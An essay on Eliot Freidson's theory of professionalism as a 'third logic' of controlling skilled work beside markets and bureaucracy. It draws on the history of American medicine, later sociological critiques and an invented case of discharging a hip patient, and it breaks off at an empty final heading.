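# Professionalism as a third logic beside markets and bureaucracy

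## Three ways of controlling skilled work

In the sociology of work, professionalism is an arrangement in which the members of an occupation decide among themselves what their work consists of, how to do it, and whether a colleague has done it well. Medicine and law are the usual examples. The American sociologist Eliot Freidson (1923–2005) called this arrangement the "third logic", alongside the market, in which customers control work by what they choose to buy, and bureaucracy, in which managers control it by command. In *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (2001), Freidson asked readers to imagine a world in which people with specialized knowledge run their own work without control by customers or managers. He then compared that world with the actual position of existing professions.

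He came to this defense late, having made his name as a critic of the freedom that doctors enjoy.

### One question, three answers

The three logics can be told apart by who decides what work to do, how to do it, and whether the result is good. Freidson (1989), in *Theory and the Professions*, based his definition on control over these decisions. He admitted that the choice was arbitrary, since one could also sort occupations by their tasks or their position in the labor market.

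| Decision | Market control | Bureaucratic control | Professional control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What work to do | What a buyer will pay for | What a manager assigns | What practitioners judge the case to need |
| How to do it | In the way the buyer prefers | By the organization's rules and orders | By standards that the occupation teaches and revises |
| Whether the result is good | The buyer judges, and returns or goes elsewhere | A superior judges, against a rule or target | Other practitioners judge |

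Freidson's 2001 book most briefly defines professionalism as institutions that let members of an occupation "make a living while controlling their own work" (quoted in Kruse, Ligtenberg and colleagues, 2020, *How the logics of the market, bureaucracy, professionalism and care are reconciled*). This excludes hobbyists, who don't make a living from their work, and most employees, whose work is controlled by somebody else.

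The case for professional control rests on the claim that the work requires discretionary judgment, meaning decisions that apply specialized knowledge to a particular case and cannot be reduced to a rule. If so, customers cannot judge the work and managers cannot specify it in advance. Professional control is just a monopoly if the claim is false, and it restricts other people even if the claim is true. According to Freidson, workers who want to control their work have to stop both consumers and executives from hiring whomever they please and judging the results by their own criteria.

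### What the word does not mean here

In ordinary English, the word "professional" usually has nothing to do with who controls the work. A professional footballer plays for money, a professional job on the kitchen is a competent one, and an employee told to be more professional is probably being asked to watch her tone. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, separate the analytical category from the rhetorical one, and point out that managers also use the word to win commitment and justify reorganizations. A company can therefore call all its staff professionals and leave them no say over any of the three decisions.

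Pay is also a poor test because professionals have to make a living. Freidson treated professions as occupations that people live by, and saw little sense in talking about serving the common good without naming the conditions that make such service possible, such as a reasonably secure income. An older tradition held that professionals stand above money. Muzio and colleagues cite the sociologist T. H. Marshall, who wrote in 1939 that the professional "is paid in order that he may work".

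Freidson was equally sceptical of defining professions by their good conduct. He observed in an early encyclopedia article (*Medical Personnel*) that people also expect plumbers to know their trade, hold a license and not cheat the customer. According to *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession*, he also asked how anyone would measure the difference between the special service orientation attributed to professions and that of a waiter.

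Freedom from interference is also not enough for professionalism. Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, gives the example of lighthouse workers, who have autonomy by default because their work interests too few people for anyone to intervene. Doctors, by contrast, have institutions that keep others out.

### A model that no real case matches

No occupation fits the third column exactly, because Freidson's model is an ideal type, a deliberately pure model against which observers compare real cases. "Ideal" here means "existing as an idea" and does not imply approval. The method follows the German sociologist Max Weber, whose account of bureaucracy is the best-known example.

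By the 1980s a number of sociologists and critics held that "profession" was only a mark of prestige, and some people inside and outside the professions wanted antitrust law to remove the privileges that went with it. Freidson called this position tenable but impoverishing, because it leaves only crude self-interest in an imaginary free market. Everything it omits (the kind of knowledge a job needs, the training, the relation to clients and to the state) then returns to the discussion ad hoc, often as an unacknowledged assumption. He also thought the popular alternatives too thin, since they picked out only one or two traits, such as dedication or long education. He therefore wanted a connected set of criteria. The 2001 book supplies it in five parts, then examines what strengthens or weakens professional control in practice, such as state policy and the type of knowledge involved.

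Distinguishing the three kinds of control lets researchers examine the parts of a job separately. Suppose an insurer decides which operations a surgeon may charge for, a hospital manager sets her timetable, and other surgeons review her complications. Researchers can establish which of these decisions has moved, and to whom, but not whether she is "really" a professional.

Kruse and colleagues looked for these logics in three for-profit Dutch nursing homes, interviewing managers, care workers, residents and relatives, among others. They found a mix of logics that varied from one aspect of care to the next. The surroundings and conditions of the homes were the most commercial part, while care staff had considerable room to attend to residents as people. Market logic was present even there, because staff who respond chiefly to what residents want are also responding to customers. The researchers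 needed a fourth logic, "care", to describe the relationship itself, which suggests that Freidson's three logics are not the only ones. The study covered only three homes, so it cannot show how common these patterns are.

An ideal type also has drawbacks. Evidence that doctors fall short of it does not refute it, because the model leads one to expect that they will. It can only be judged by whether it is useful. It is also easy to slip from describing a pure case to recommending it, which is a risk in Freidson's work because he did both in the same book.

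### Sending a patient home

Take an invented case. A widow of seventy-eight is five days past a hip operation. Can she go home?

Under market control, whoever pays decides. If the patient is paying, she weighs another night in hospital against its price. More often an insurer pays, and it stops after day five. One advantage is that nobody keeps her in against her will, and a hospital that keeps patients unnecessarily loses business. But she cannot tell whether the swelling in her calf is trivial or dangerous, and the insurer can compare prices very well but won't be hurt if she falls on the stairs at home. A patient with less money goes home sooner, whatever the state of her calf. As early as 1989 Freidson complained that the third parties paying American medical bills had designed their reimbursement rules to exploit commercial incentives, so that some of the "commercialism" people blamed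 on doctors came from the payers.

Under bureaucratic control, a manager who has to free twelve beds by noon discharges the patients who meet a written list of criteria: a normal temperature, the ability to walk ten metres, and pain that tablets can manage. The list treats everyone alike, which prevents favoritism, and it leaves a record for which somebody can be held accountable. The manager can also see the queue in the emergency department, which staff at the bedside cannot. But a widow with a fracture may meet every criterion and live on the third floor without a lift. A longer list could cover her situation but would still omit something that matters for the next patient. The manager's target counts empty beds, so if she returns with a second fracture, she is counted as a new admission. *Health‐care professionals’ experiences of patient participation among older patients in intermediate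 care*, which uses Freidson's three logics, describes the same strain in rehabilitation, where tailoring care to the patient takes discretion, which conflicts with the idea that efficiency comes mainly from standard routines.

Under professional control, a doctor decides when the widow can go home. She sees the widow grip the bed rail, asks about the stairs, and keeps her until Monday. Neither the insurer nor the manager may overrule the doctor, but other doctors may. They read the notes, and at the weekly review they can ask why this patient stayed when a similar one left. If the doctor answered to nobody, she would have personal freedom, but the occupation would not control the work.

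When it works, this is the only version in which the person deciding both understands the calf and knows about the stairs. It is also expensive, and the doctor has no particular reason to think about the people waiting for the bed. Its worst weakness is that it depends on the weekly review. If the colleagues do not look, or look and keep quiet, the widow's only protection is the doctor's conscience.

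### How Freidson changed his mind

Freidson spent the first half of his career showing that the colleagues often kept quiet. He came to the subject more or less by accident. According to Pereira Neto's *Eliot Freidson* (2009), he was out of work in 1955, with a Chicago doctorate and two small children, when he took a one-year research post at Montefiore Hospital in New York. He had until then written on whatever his jobs required, but he wrote about medicine and the professions for the rest of his life.

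The encyclopedia article *Medical Personnel* sets out what Freidson and others had found by the mid-1960s. In a large group practice that Freidson studied with Buford Rhea, doctors could see a good deal of one another's work but mostly kept their complaints to themselves. Each knew a little about his colleagues' work, and nobody combined what they knew. The group had no sanction between a private word and expulsion. Mary Goss, another sociologist, studied a setting with a formal hierarchy, where senior physicians had the right to give orders about a case but very rarely did. They gave advice instead, which the junior doctor could reject so long as he could justify his own course and took responsibility for the outcome.

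Outside such organizations, the main sanction was what earlier writers had called the boycott, in which a doctor stops referring patients to a colleague whose work he thinks is poor. But the colleague carries on practicing among doctors with standards like his own, and those who disapprove of him can no longer see what he does. A single licensed profession thus comes to contain groups with very different standards, some of which hardly know of each other.

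Freidson did not accept the argument, made by defenders of medicine, that supervision has to be loose because the work is uncertain and calls for judgment and risk. Much everyday medicine is routine, and some errors are so plain that a court can infer negligence from the result, yet the profession as such had no formal procedures for dealing even with those. He suspected that doctors exaggerated the uncertainty because each faced the blame alone.

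*Profession of Medicine* (1970) turned these findings into a general criticism. According to Wolinsky, organized medicine in the United States had won its autonomy around 1910 by promising good care in exchange for a near-monopoly. Once it had the monopoly, no outsider could check whether it kept the promise. Freidson wrote that autonomy had given medicine a "self-deceiving vision" of its own objectivity and virtue, and a "mistaken arrogance" about its mission. He blamed the profession's structure rather than the people who entered it, which implies that better recruits would develop the same faults.

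The threat that worried Freidson then began to change. In the mid-1980s, answering sociologists who believed doctors were losing their position, he granted that individual physicians increasingly took orders but insisted that the orders came from other physicians. By the end of the decade, Freidson (1989) was warning in *Medical Work in America* that American health policy would force doctors to work mechanically and treat patients like industrial objects. In the 2001 book, he concludes that the attacks on professions endanger their ethical independence more than their institutional privileges. By ethical independence he means the freedom to refuse when others want to use expert knowledge for profit and efficiency without providing its benefits to everyone in need.

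His later defense of professional control is consistent with his earlier criticism of it. In 1989 he still wrote that the claims of professions are "rarely, if ever," matched by their performance, and his later argument doesn't depend on the doctors of the 1960s having policed each other any better than he said. He seems to have changed what he was comparing, first judging medicine against its own promises, where it did badly, and later judging professional control against markets and bureaucracy, when both were gaining ground. One can accept both judgments and conclude that professional control has a known defect but is worth defending because the alternatives have worse ones. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, which the hospital example does not settle.

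### When the expert has an employer

Freidson noted that salaried practice is far more common than solo practice in most professions, and he thought the familiar picture of a doctor or lawyer working alone in an office was a poor guide even to the past. Muzio and colleagues add that this picture is largely Anglo-American; in France, the state kept much expert work under its influence. They also distinguish organizations in which professionals own or control the main assets, such as law firms, from those that employ professionals within a wider bureaucracy under outside control. Hospitals and schools belong to the second group, as do, arguably, expert departments in large corporations.

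Employment does not automatically weaken professional control. In *Medical Personnel* Freidson thought that large organizations offered the best chance of such control, because doctors there, unlike solo practitioners, can observe and depend on one another. But he was thinking of organizations in which doctors held the positions of authority. Where others hold them, the employer is in effect a single client who also controls the expert's salary, and Freidson observed that clients who are few, well organized and powerful "call many of the shots". He drew on a study of Chicago lawyers by John Heinz and Edward Laumann, in which the prestigious attorneys serving corporations had less power over their clients than neighborhood lawyers had over theirs.

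Under the rule, only a doctor may discharge the widow. The manager respects this and never orders anyone to send a patient home. But he decides whose contract to renew in the spring, and he has noticed which doctor keeps people until Monday. The doctor knows this when she next decides whether a patient can leave. A lawyer on a company's payroll faces the same difficulty, as does a researcher at an AI company who judges whether a system is safe to release. What would it take for professional control to hold when the expert is someone's employee?

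## The five parts of Freidson's model

An employer who dislikes an expert's answer has several ways around it. He can write a rule that leaves nothing to judge, or give the decision to somebody else on the staff. He can hire a more agreeable expert, or train one himself. He can also persuade the expert that the firm's income comes first. Each of the five parts of Freidson's ideal type makes one of these moves harder:

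1. The work applies specialized knowledge that the wider society recognizes as such, and applying it takes discretionary judgment.
2. The occupation has jurisdiction over its tasks, meaning the recognized and exclusive right to perform or supervise them, and it settles the boundaries by negotiating with other occupations.
3. Credentials shelter its members in the labor market, because employers and clients may not give the work to people who lack them.
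4. The occupation controls the training that leads to the credentials, and this training takes place away from the job, usually in a university.
5. Members hold an ideology that ranks good work above income.

Freidson held that markets and bureaucracies also need their own kinds of knowledge, organization, career, education and ideology. The three logics compare as follows in their pure forms.

| | Market | Bureaucracy | Profession |
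|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Everyday knowledge, enough for buyers to choose for themselves | General managerial knowledge, which directs workers with little discretion | Specialized knowledge applied with discretion |
| Division of labor | Shifts with what buyers want | Managers plan it | Occupations negotiate it |
| Career | Irregular, following demand | Up the ladder of one organization | Within one occupation, often across several employers |
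| Training | Short, or whatever the worker picks up | The employer trains people for its own jobs | The occupation runs schools outside the workplace |
| Ideology | The customer knows best | Good management makes work efficient | Good work comes before gain |

### Knowledge that leaves room for judgment

The first chapter of Freidson's 2001 book discusses the pin factory that Adam Smith described in 1776. One worker draws out the wire, another straightens it, and others cut it, point it or attach the head, so no one makes a whole pin. Freidson calls this mechanical specialization, because the factory's plan leaves each worker as little discretion as possible and almost any adult could do the job. Discretionary specialization can be just as narrow, but it requires judgment. A surgeon may operate only on hands and still have to decide what each hand needs. Much of her work will be routine,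 but she has to notice when the routine does not fit.

The skilled crafts also need discretion, but Freidson distinguished them from the professions by how people learn the work. An apprentice learns mainly by practice on the job, while a professional first learns a body of abstract theory from books and teachers. Freidson rejected the idea that craftsmen use their hands and professionals their minds, since almost all human work requires thought.

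Freidson wrote of work that people *believe* to be specialized and impossible to standardize, and he allowed that whether it really is "may be a matter of opinion". The independence that a profession draws from its knowledge therefore depends on this belief. If a hospital manager convinces the insurer, and eventually the doctors, that a checklist predicts falls at home as well as a doctor does, the case for leaving the discharge decision to a doctor is gone, even if the manager is wrong. If the manager is right, the other four parts of the model only protect a monopoly.

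### Who draws the boundaries

In the pin factory, the owner decides what each job includes. Freidson points out that these jobs have no identity outside the factory, since people know the man who whitens pins as an unskilled worker or as an employee of that firm. A surgeon, by contrast, has the same occupation in any hospital. In the ideal type, surgeons agree with anesthetists and nurses on who does what, and the agreement holds wherever they work. A hospital cannot change the job for its own convenience, and a surgeon who quits can do the same work elsewhere.

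Jurisdiction also covers judging the work. For full occupational control, Freidson required that only members of the occupation supervise and evaluate one another. Otherwise a manager can take a decision away from a doctor without overruling her, by creating a post of discharge coordinator with the final say and leaving the doctor only to advise.

The right extends only to the occupation's own tasks. Freidson distinguished it from collective workers' control, in which the workforce runs the whole division of labor. Doctors who decide when to discharge patients do not necessarily control the number of beds or the budget, and a shortage of beds may leave them with only bad options.

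### A shelter in the labor market

The third part gives members of the occupation a dependable living. In 1989 Freidson disagreed with the legal scholar Richard Abel, who thought the number of qualified competitors mattered most, since scarcity raises incomes. Freidson cared more about the security of the income than its size. A rule that reserves the work for people with the credential provides that security even when they are numerous and compete hard with one another.

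Security helps a professional refuse an employer's demands. A hospital can dismiss a doctor who won't send a patient home, but it must replace her with another doctor, who learned much the same standards. This requirement protects the standards better than it protects the dismissed doctor. The protection is weaker when doctors are plentiful, because a hospital with forty applicants can look for one who discharges patients sooner. So for an employed professional, the number of competitors matters more than Freidson's remark suggests.

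The shelter also sustains the training. Freidson argued that an occupation can control training for its work only if it controls enough of the labor market to offer a living to those who complete the training. Few people would spend ten years qualifying for work that an employer could give to anyone.

### Training away from the job

A professional school creates the job of full-time teacher, which the crafts lack. Because these teachers don't have to earn a living by practicing, they have time for research, and through them the profession produces its own innovations. Freidson considered this a large advantage. Craft workers must constantly defend their work against new methods and substitutes that outsiders invent, while a profession with its own researchers can hope to invent new methods itself and teach them to its students.

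Students also learn what counts as good work before they are hired, from people who will not employ them. When a manager later tells a young doctor that "here we do it differently", she can compare his way with the standard she learned in school. If the hospital had trained her, its way would be the only one she knew. This benefit shrinks if future employers pay for the school, or if knowledge advances so fast that the leading work happens in firms and teachers have to learn it from them.

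### An ideology of good work

The fifth part is an ideology, a shared belief that the quality of the work and its use to people matter more than what it earns. This belief gives professionals a reason to use the other four parts to resist an employer. Without it, an occupation could easily use them to raise its prices. *Medical professionalism in a commercialized health care market*, an essay that applies Freidson's model to American doctors, calls the ideology the most important part of medical professionalism.

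The ideology also helps persuade others to grant the monopoly. Freidson observed that nobody willingly grants a monopoly without some assurance that its holders will not abuse it, so the leaders of an occupation have to claim that its members are unusually devoted to their clients. A code of ethics shows outsiders that the occupation worries about abuse, and it provides guidelines for acting against members who commit it. An observer cannot tell from the code alone how much the occupation uses it to act against those members.

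In his early encyclopedia article, Freidson contrasted two ways of thinking about professionals. In the first, a professional is a particular kind of person who has absorbed certain values in training, so a bad doctor is the result of poor education or defective character. In the second, a profession is a group of workers who share a position in society and in the division of labor. Four parts of his later model belong to the second view, but the fifth, the ideology, brings back much of the first.

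### What the model needs from outside

A profession cannot create this arrangement by itself. Apart from soldiers, police and some criminals, Freidson wrote, occupations have no real power of their own. They have knowledge and skill, which influence other people only if those people value them. Someone with power, usually the state, has to forbid outsiders to do the work. Wolinsky accordingly describes autonomy as always a legal grant. A profession therefore depends on government for its independence from customers and employers.

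The grant lasts only while powerful people continue to approve of it. Navarro (1988), in *Professional Dominance or Proletarianization*, quotes Freidson's early statement that the dominant elite must remain persuaded of "the positive value or at least the harmlessness" of the profession's work. Navarro objected that Freidson never explained how this elite is connected to the state, and so left the source of the state's power unexamined. This matters in practice because the owners of hospitals and insurance companies may influence the government that the profession relies on to protect it from them.

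States also differ in how much they organize the professions. An older essay by Freidson, reprinted in *Professionalism Reborn* (2013), describes the British and American states of the nineteenth century as comparatively passive. An occupation there had to set up its own schools and credentials and then ask the state to shelter it from competition. Because these countries were committed to free markets, it needed a special justification, which it found in the old learned professions' reputation for expertise and integrity. In much of continental Europe, the state organized more of the training and employment itself. A French engineer owed his position to one of the *grandes écoles*, the elite state colleges, and if he was salaried, he was likely to think of himself as an official of a certain rank rather than as an engineer.

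Freidson concluded that "profession", meaning an occupation with its own distinctive institutions, applies only to a limited number of countries in a particular period. His five-part model is more abstract, but it still generalizes from a few cases, mostly from English-speaking countries. The French case suggests that experts can have security and high standing without an occupation that controls their training, but it leaves open whether they can refuse the state that trained and employs them.

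The second outside condition is an association. Practitioners cannot each negotiate with a government, so one body has to speak for all of them, including those who never joined. The same body also lobbies on whatever affects its members' interests. When it tells a legislature that a new rule would endanger patients, the legislature has to work out whether the warning reflects the discipline's expert judgment or an effort to protect members' interests.

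An occupation's independence from employers also depends on its kind of knowledge. In his history of specialization, Freidson notes that some occupations could sell their services directly to the public, as physicians and lawyers did in some times and places. Chemists and most engineers worked for industrial enterprises from early on, and most scholarly disciplines relied on university teaching for income. A doctor who falls out with a hospital may be able to open an office, but a chemist who knows how to run a large plant needs an employer that has one, however good the chemist's credentials are.

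### American medicine from the 1950s to 2000

American medicine was closer to the ideal type in the middle of the twentieth century than at its end, though some of the five parts weakened more than others. Freidson traced the change to the growth of a market-based health care system that treated patients as consumers, and to pressure to reduce what the state and consumers paid.

*Medical professionalism in a commercialized health care market*, written when American health care had become a $2 trillion industry, finds that doctors' scientific and technical authority was still increasing. Their freedom to use that authority, however, was not increasing. Under managed care, insurance plans tried to control spending by contracting with doctors on the plans' own terms. In *Arnold Relman on the Crisis of Medical Training*, Relman recalls that these contracts defined how doctors would be paid and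 often regulated the procedures under which they could practice. An insurer can refuse to pay for a sixth day in hospital without disputing the doctor's knowledge, but somebody else then has to pay if the patient stays.

Doctors kept most of their jurisdiction. Nurses took on more responsibility, and hospitals employed more physician assistants and technicians, but the essay on commercialized medicine predicted that doctors would still manage care. According to *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession*, Freidson's original theory of professional dominance almost ruled out a decline in medicine's power, but by 1985 he had narrowed it to control over subordinate health workers and the power of licensure.

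The license still legally barred other people from practicing medicine, but this shelter from rival occupations gave doctors little protection from a large buyer, because it could not supply them with patients. According to Relman, as the plans enrolled more patients, doctors who wanted to treat those patients had no choice but to accept the contracts.

Medical schools remained in the profession's hands, though their fees affected which specialties graduates chose. *Medical professionalism in a commercialized health care market* describes how the better-paid procedural specialties particularly attracted new doctors with large educational debts. It adds that specialization is compatible with ethical practice but often leaves fewer chances for personal contact with patients.

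According to the essay, the ideology suffered most. Investor-owned companies entered health care to maximize their income, most nonprofit institutions imitated them to survive, and many doctors came to accept that a medical practice is essentially a business. The essay gives no measure of how doctors' treatment of patients changed, and it concedes that greed had always driven some doctors. Freidson's studies of the 1960s also give reason to doubt that an earlier generation lived by the ideology. The clearer change was that by 1995 doctors often had contracts that rewarded them for putting income first, which in 1955 had been a matter of personal choice.

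Freidson concluded that medicine had lost some control over its work and that all the major American professions had lost public trust. But he did not expect medicine to decline indefinitely, because its human appeal is too strong and it is too useful to governments in carrying out policy. He also saw private capital moving into the professions in other Western countries, though not yet as far as in the United States.

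### The charge of monopoly

Economists had long described professions as closed labor markets, and *Professionalism Reborn* names Milton Friedman among them. In the 1970s, the sociologist Magali Sarfatti Larson developed this criticism into a historical account. Larson (2018) explained that she had called the rise of professions a "project" because actual reformers and practitioners led it. The project converted one scarce resource into another by linking advanced education to the more desirable jobs.

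Freidson accepted that professions are monopolies and argued that they need to be. He thought critics who see only privilege overlook the discipline, a coherent body of knowledge and skill that a group maintains within an organized division of labor. No discipline can exist without what Weber called social closure, in which a group reserves certain opportunities for its members. A monopoly lowers the risk that the knowledge will be diluted, and credentials keep the monopoly in place. Freidson therefore wanted to restore the reputation of credentials and keep them free of corruption and social exclusion. Adam Smith, generally hostile to the monopolies of the trades, had also defended the privileges of professions, arguing that their work requires trust.

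This reply justifies some closure but does not settle how much. Physicists and historians maintain demanding disciplines even though anyone may lawfully do physics or write history. Only their university appointments are closed to outsiders. Friedman thought licensing more harmful than certification, in which an authority vouches for qualified people but customers may still hire anyone else. Certification might well keep a discipline alive. It would do much less to protect an employed professional who refuses to approve something, because her employer could lawfully give the decision to someone without the certificate. The case for reserving a task by law therefore depends more on protecting refusals than on preserving knowledge, and it covers only tasks where a refusal is worth protecting.

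### Keeping the privileges and losing the independence

Freidson concluded in 2001 that the professions' ethical independence was in more danger than their privileges. One reason is that governments and employers have their own uses for the privileges. Large, complex societies depend on credentials to decide who may do complicated work, as Freidson had noted in 1989, and people in power are cautious about changing the arrangement. Only revolutions had produced sweeping changes, and even then the privileges came back in virtually every case.

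People in power have more use for a profession's credentials than for its members' refusals. An insurer, for example, wants the doctors in its network to be licensed but doesn't want them to contest its decisions. A profession could therefore keep its title, schools, license and good income while its members gradually stopped objecting.

The attacks may also do harm by teaching the public to regard every appeal to professional ethics as a cover for self-interest. A doctor who objects for her patient's sake would then sound as if she were defending her fee. Freidson did not think the professions could win the argument by defending their privileges alone. His remedy was to rebuild trust in professional work and strengthen its ethics by appealing to values that outlast any particular time and place.

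The claim is hard to test. Researchers can count licenses and compare incomes, but a discharge form looks the same whether the doctor agreed with the insurer or gave up arguing. Freidson considered information about how professionals practice by far the weakest part of what sociologists knew about them. His conclusion is best read as a warning that a profession's surviving privileges are poor evidence that its members can still refuse demands they disagree with.

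### From control to service

An occupation could have all five parts and still serve the public badly. The five parts give practitioners control over their work, but the work serves the public only if practitioners use that control for the public's benefit more reliably than buyers or managers would. Showing that they do requires separate evidence about their behavior.

According to *Professionalism Reborn*, most sociologists before the 1960s saw professions as occupations distinguished by service to public needs. If service is part of the definition, an occupation that fails to serve isn't a profession, so no evidence can show that professions fail to serve. Freidson defined professions by control, so he could not take their service for granted.

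The difficulty of the work does not by itself justify professional freedom. Donaldson's review of *Profession of Medicine* lists unusual skill and knowledge first among the claims on which Freidson thought that freedom rests. But superior skill shows at most that outsiders would judge the work badly. Insiders who judge it very well may still decide in their own favor.

Professions have usually said that they choose people of good character. Freidson recalled that they once treated family and ethnic origin, religion, class, gender and race as signs that a recruit could be trusted. Later they relied more on tests of competence and courses in ethics. The earlier methods were plainly a way of excluding people, and a test of competence does not show how a doctor will behave when acting in a patient's interest costs her money. The public can't judge this very well either. In Wolinsky's account,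 the public grants autonomy once it recognizes that an occupation is oriented to service, but by this he means that the occupation professes to follow its ethical code.

Discipline by colleagues is a better candidate, since it does not require every practitioner to be virtuous. It does require colleagues to look at one another's work and act on what they find, and Freidson had observed that doctors in the 1960s were reluctant to do this. Fear of losing the monopoly might push them into it. He agreed that a profession has more trouble defending its monopoly when the public sees gross failures, but he expected the pressure to work slowly, partly because the evidence of failure is often ambiguous.

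If outsiders cannot judge the work, they also cannot easily check whether practitioners deserve their trust. *The Lay Referral System* traces Freidson's concern with this problem to a 1960 paper based on interviews with patients. The doctor has power because the doctor knows why the patient is ill and the patient doesn't. After that paper, Freidson remained concerned with how to control professionals' tendency to monopolize such power.

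Outsiders can break part of the circle without learning medicine. They may be unable to read an X-ray, but they can find out whether the weekly review took place, who spoke, and what happened to the doctor whose patients kept coming back. Freidson wanted outsiders to do this by observing practice first-hand and interviewing the people in it. Little information existed about professionals' practices, and professionals dominated its interpretation despite frequent conflicts of interest. Such studies can establish that colleagues check one another, but are less able to establish that the colleagues are right.

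Even a skilled and conscientious profession has no special authority on some questions. A doctor can estimate how likely a patient is to fall at home, but medical expertise can't determine how many other people should wait in the emergency department, or for how long, so that the patient can stay in a hospital bed and avoid that risk. Whoever controls the bed decides this anyway. Freidson argued in *Profession of Medicine* that lay people should have as much part as experts in deciding moral and evaluative matters. By that standard, a profession that controlled every aspect of its work would have too much power.

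## Whether professional control survives inside large organizations

Most American doctors are now employees, and the number of administrative jobs in health care has grown far faster than the number of practicing physicians, Berg reports in *Health care administrators must not be medical decision-makers*. Berg was writing for the American Medical Association, the country's main doctors' organization, which is a party to the dispute over who makes medical decisions, but sociologists had been describing the move into organizations for decades.

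In Freidson's model, professionals can be employees and still control their work, because control depends on who sets and judges the work rather than who pays the salary. Many sociologists doubt that the two can be separated so easily. Some expected employers to destroy professional control, while others think professional and managerial work have mixed so thoroughly that a separate "third logic" no longer describes either.

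### Predictions of decline

In 1973 the sociologist Marie Haug predicted that professions would lose their monopoly over knowledge, the public's belief in their devotion to service, and their authority over clients. She expected computers to spread the knowledge and better-educated clients to question what professionals told them. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* reports that a survey she conducted with Bebe Lavin in 1976 found a sizable minority of citizens willing to challenge a doctor's authority. Freidson replied that confidence in doctors had fallen no further than confidence in other prestigious groups, and that complex knowledge was growing faster than patients could learn it.

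In 1985, John McKinlay and Joan Arches argued that capitalism was turning doctors into salaried, supervised and easily replaced employees, much like factory workers. They expected the rising number of doctors to weaken the profession's bargaining power, and specialization to break medical work into pieces that took less skill. They were right that doctors would become salaried, but their claim about skill is much weaker. Doctors had pursued specialization since about 1900 for the income, the prestige and the more interesting work, and *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* finds no evidence that it had lowered their skill or pay.

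Other writers preferred the term "corporatization", which refers to the controls that employed doctors complained of, such as reviews of the care they ordered, pay tied to incentives, and restrictions on how they practiced. Corporate managers work under similar controls, so it is odd to treat these controls as a sign that doctors have become like factory workers. They do show that an individual doctor can lose much of her freedom while keeping her license, skill and income. This leaves open whether the profession as a whole also loses control.

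### Orders from other doctors

In his 1984 essay *The Changing Nature of Professional Control*, Freidson argued that a profession need not lose control of its work inside large organizations. He agreed that formal rules and reviews were replacing informal understandings among colleagues, but pointed out that members of the profession wrote the rules and carried out the reviews. He saw the profession dividing into ordinary practitioners, an administrative elite that manages them, and a knowledge elite, mostly in universities and research, that sets their standards.

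Suppose the hospital in the earlier example adopts a guideline under which hip patients with the same test results as the widow go home on the fifth day, and a medical director enforces it. The doctors at the bedside no longer decide when these patients go home. But in Freidson's view, the medical profession still controls the work, because geriatricians wrote the guideline using trials run by other doctors, and the medical director is also a doctor.

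By the standard of Freidson's own early research, review by a professional elite could even be progress. A medical director with everyone's records can put together what the colleagues in his group-practice study each knew only in part. Adler and Kwon (2007), in *Community, Market, and Hierarchy in the Evolving Organization of Professional Work*, describe professional freedom as a bargain in which practitioners accept discipline from their peers to escape control by managers and customers. They add that professionals have historically resisted checks on their methods and results, even by peers, and have been more comfortable with control over who enters the profession, through accredited schools and long training. An elite that reviews practice would be enforcing the peer discipline that doctors had neglected.

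The medical director is the weak point in professional control because he is a doctor who may also have a budget to meet. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* criticizes theories that do not distinguish a salaried doctor who treats patients from a director who supervises a large staff with an eye on the firm's profits. If the director enforces discharge on the fifth day because the trials support it, the profession controls the decision, but if he does so because the board wants the beds, the board controls it through him. The instruction looks the same to an outsider either way, so who appoints the director and who can remove him are better evidence of control than his qualifications.

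The knowledge elite can also lose control of the standards it writes. Computer systems that compare doctors' practices were already in use in the 1980s. Freidson thought a small group of physicians helped develop them. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* allows that he may be right, but objects that the systems still let outsiders evaluate doctors' performance. Once specialists have turned their judgment into a score, an insurer can apply the score without consulting them. Reay, Goodrick and Hinings (2016), in *Institutionalization and Professionalization*, cite scholars who for this reason regard the spread of clinical guidelines as a move toward bureaucratic control. How much control doctors keep depends largely on whether they may depart from a guideline when a case does not fit, and on who hears their reasons.

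### Professional standards written by the employer

In work published from the early 2000s, the British sociologist Julia Evetts worried that organizational professionalism was replacing occupational professionalism. In the occupational kind, colleagues hold authority over the work, clients and employers trust practitioners to use discretion, and professional bodies monitor a code of ethics. In the organizational kind, managers hold authority and control staff through standard procedures, targets and performance reviews, which they present as what a professional would want to do anyway.

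An employer has good reason to appeal to professionalism instead of giving orders. A nurse who thinks that being professional includes finishing the paperwork after her shift needs no supervisor to keep her there. In Freidson's terms, the employer has provided its own version of the ideology of good work, which the employee may sincerely hold. Evetts's distinction between occupational and organizational professionalism therefore explains how an occupation can adopt more of the language of professionalism while losing control of its work.

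The two kinds of professionalism often overlap in practice, which limits what the distinction can settle. A hospital may write a surgical college's standards into its own contracts, so that its surgeons follow the same standards on the authority of both. The difference appears when the hospital wants to change a standard and the college does not. If the surgeons must follow the hospital's version, their professionalism is organizational, even if the hospital's standards had matched the college's until then.

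### Doctors who also manage

Evetts's two types still depend on a separation between profession and organization that the Dutch scholar Mirko Noordegraaf has questioned. In 2007 he contrasted "pure" professionalism, in which an association of practitioners controls the content of the work, with "hybrid" professionalism, in which practitioners have to connect their expertise with other disciplines, limited budgets and the organization around them. He later argued that even the word "hybrid" keeps profession and organization too far apart, and that professionals should treat organizing as part of their own work.

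Many doctors already combine professional and managerial work. McGivern, Currie and Waring use "hybrids" for professionals who manage professional work, their colleagues and other staff, such as physician executives in American hospitals and medical managers in Canada and Britain. *Medical doctors in healthcare leadership* uses a related term, "organized professionalism", for medical practice increasingly embedded in organizations. *A manager in the minds of doctors*, a comparison of European hospitals, criticizes Freidson directly. It associates his third logic with the assumption that professionals and managers are opponents, which obscures mixed arrangements and understates how far professionalism can change.

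Freidson could fairly reply that an ideal type is supposed to be purer than any real hospital, and that nobody can recognize a mixture without first describing its parts. But if nearly every professional now works in the same sort of mixture, a model of that mixture might be more useful than a model of its parts. Noordegraaf also has a good point about the quality of the work. The widow with the new hip needs a physiotherapist, a home visit and some plan for the stairs. Even a doctor who is good at spotting a swollen calf gives her worse care if they cannot arrange these things.

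But calling a job hybrid doesn't tell us who prevails when its parts conflict. A clinical director who cuts the ward's budget in the morning and sees patients in the afternoon is a hybrid whether she protects the sixth day or abolishes it. Researchers who interview her about how she reconciles the two roles would still need to ask what happens if she refuses to make the cut. Freidson's question therefore still needs an answer, even if his picture of opposing camps is wrong.

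### Work that depends on trust

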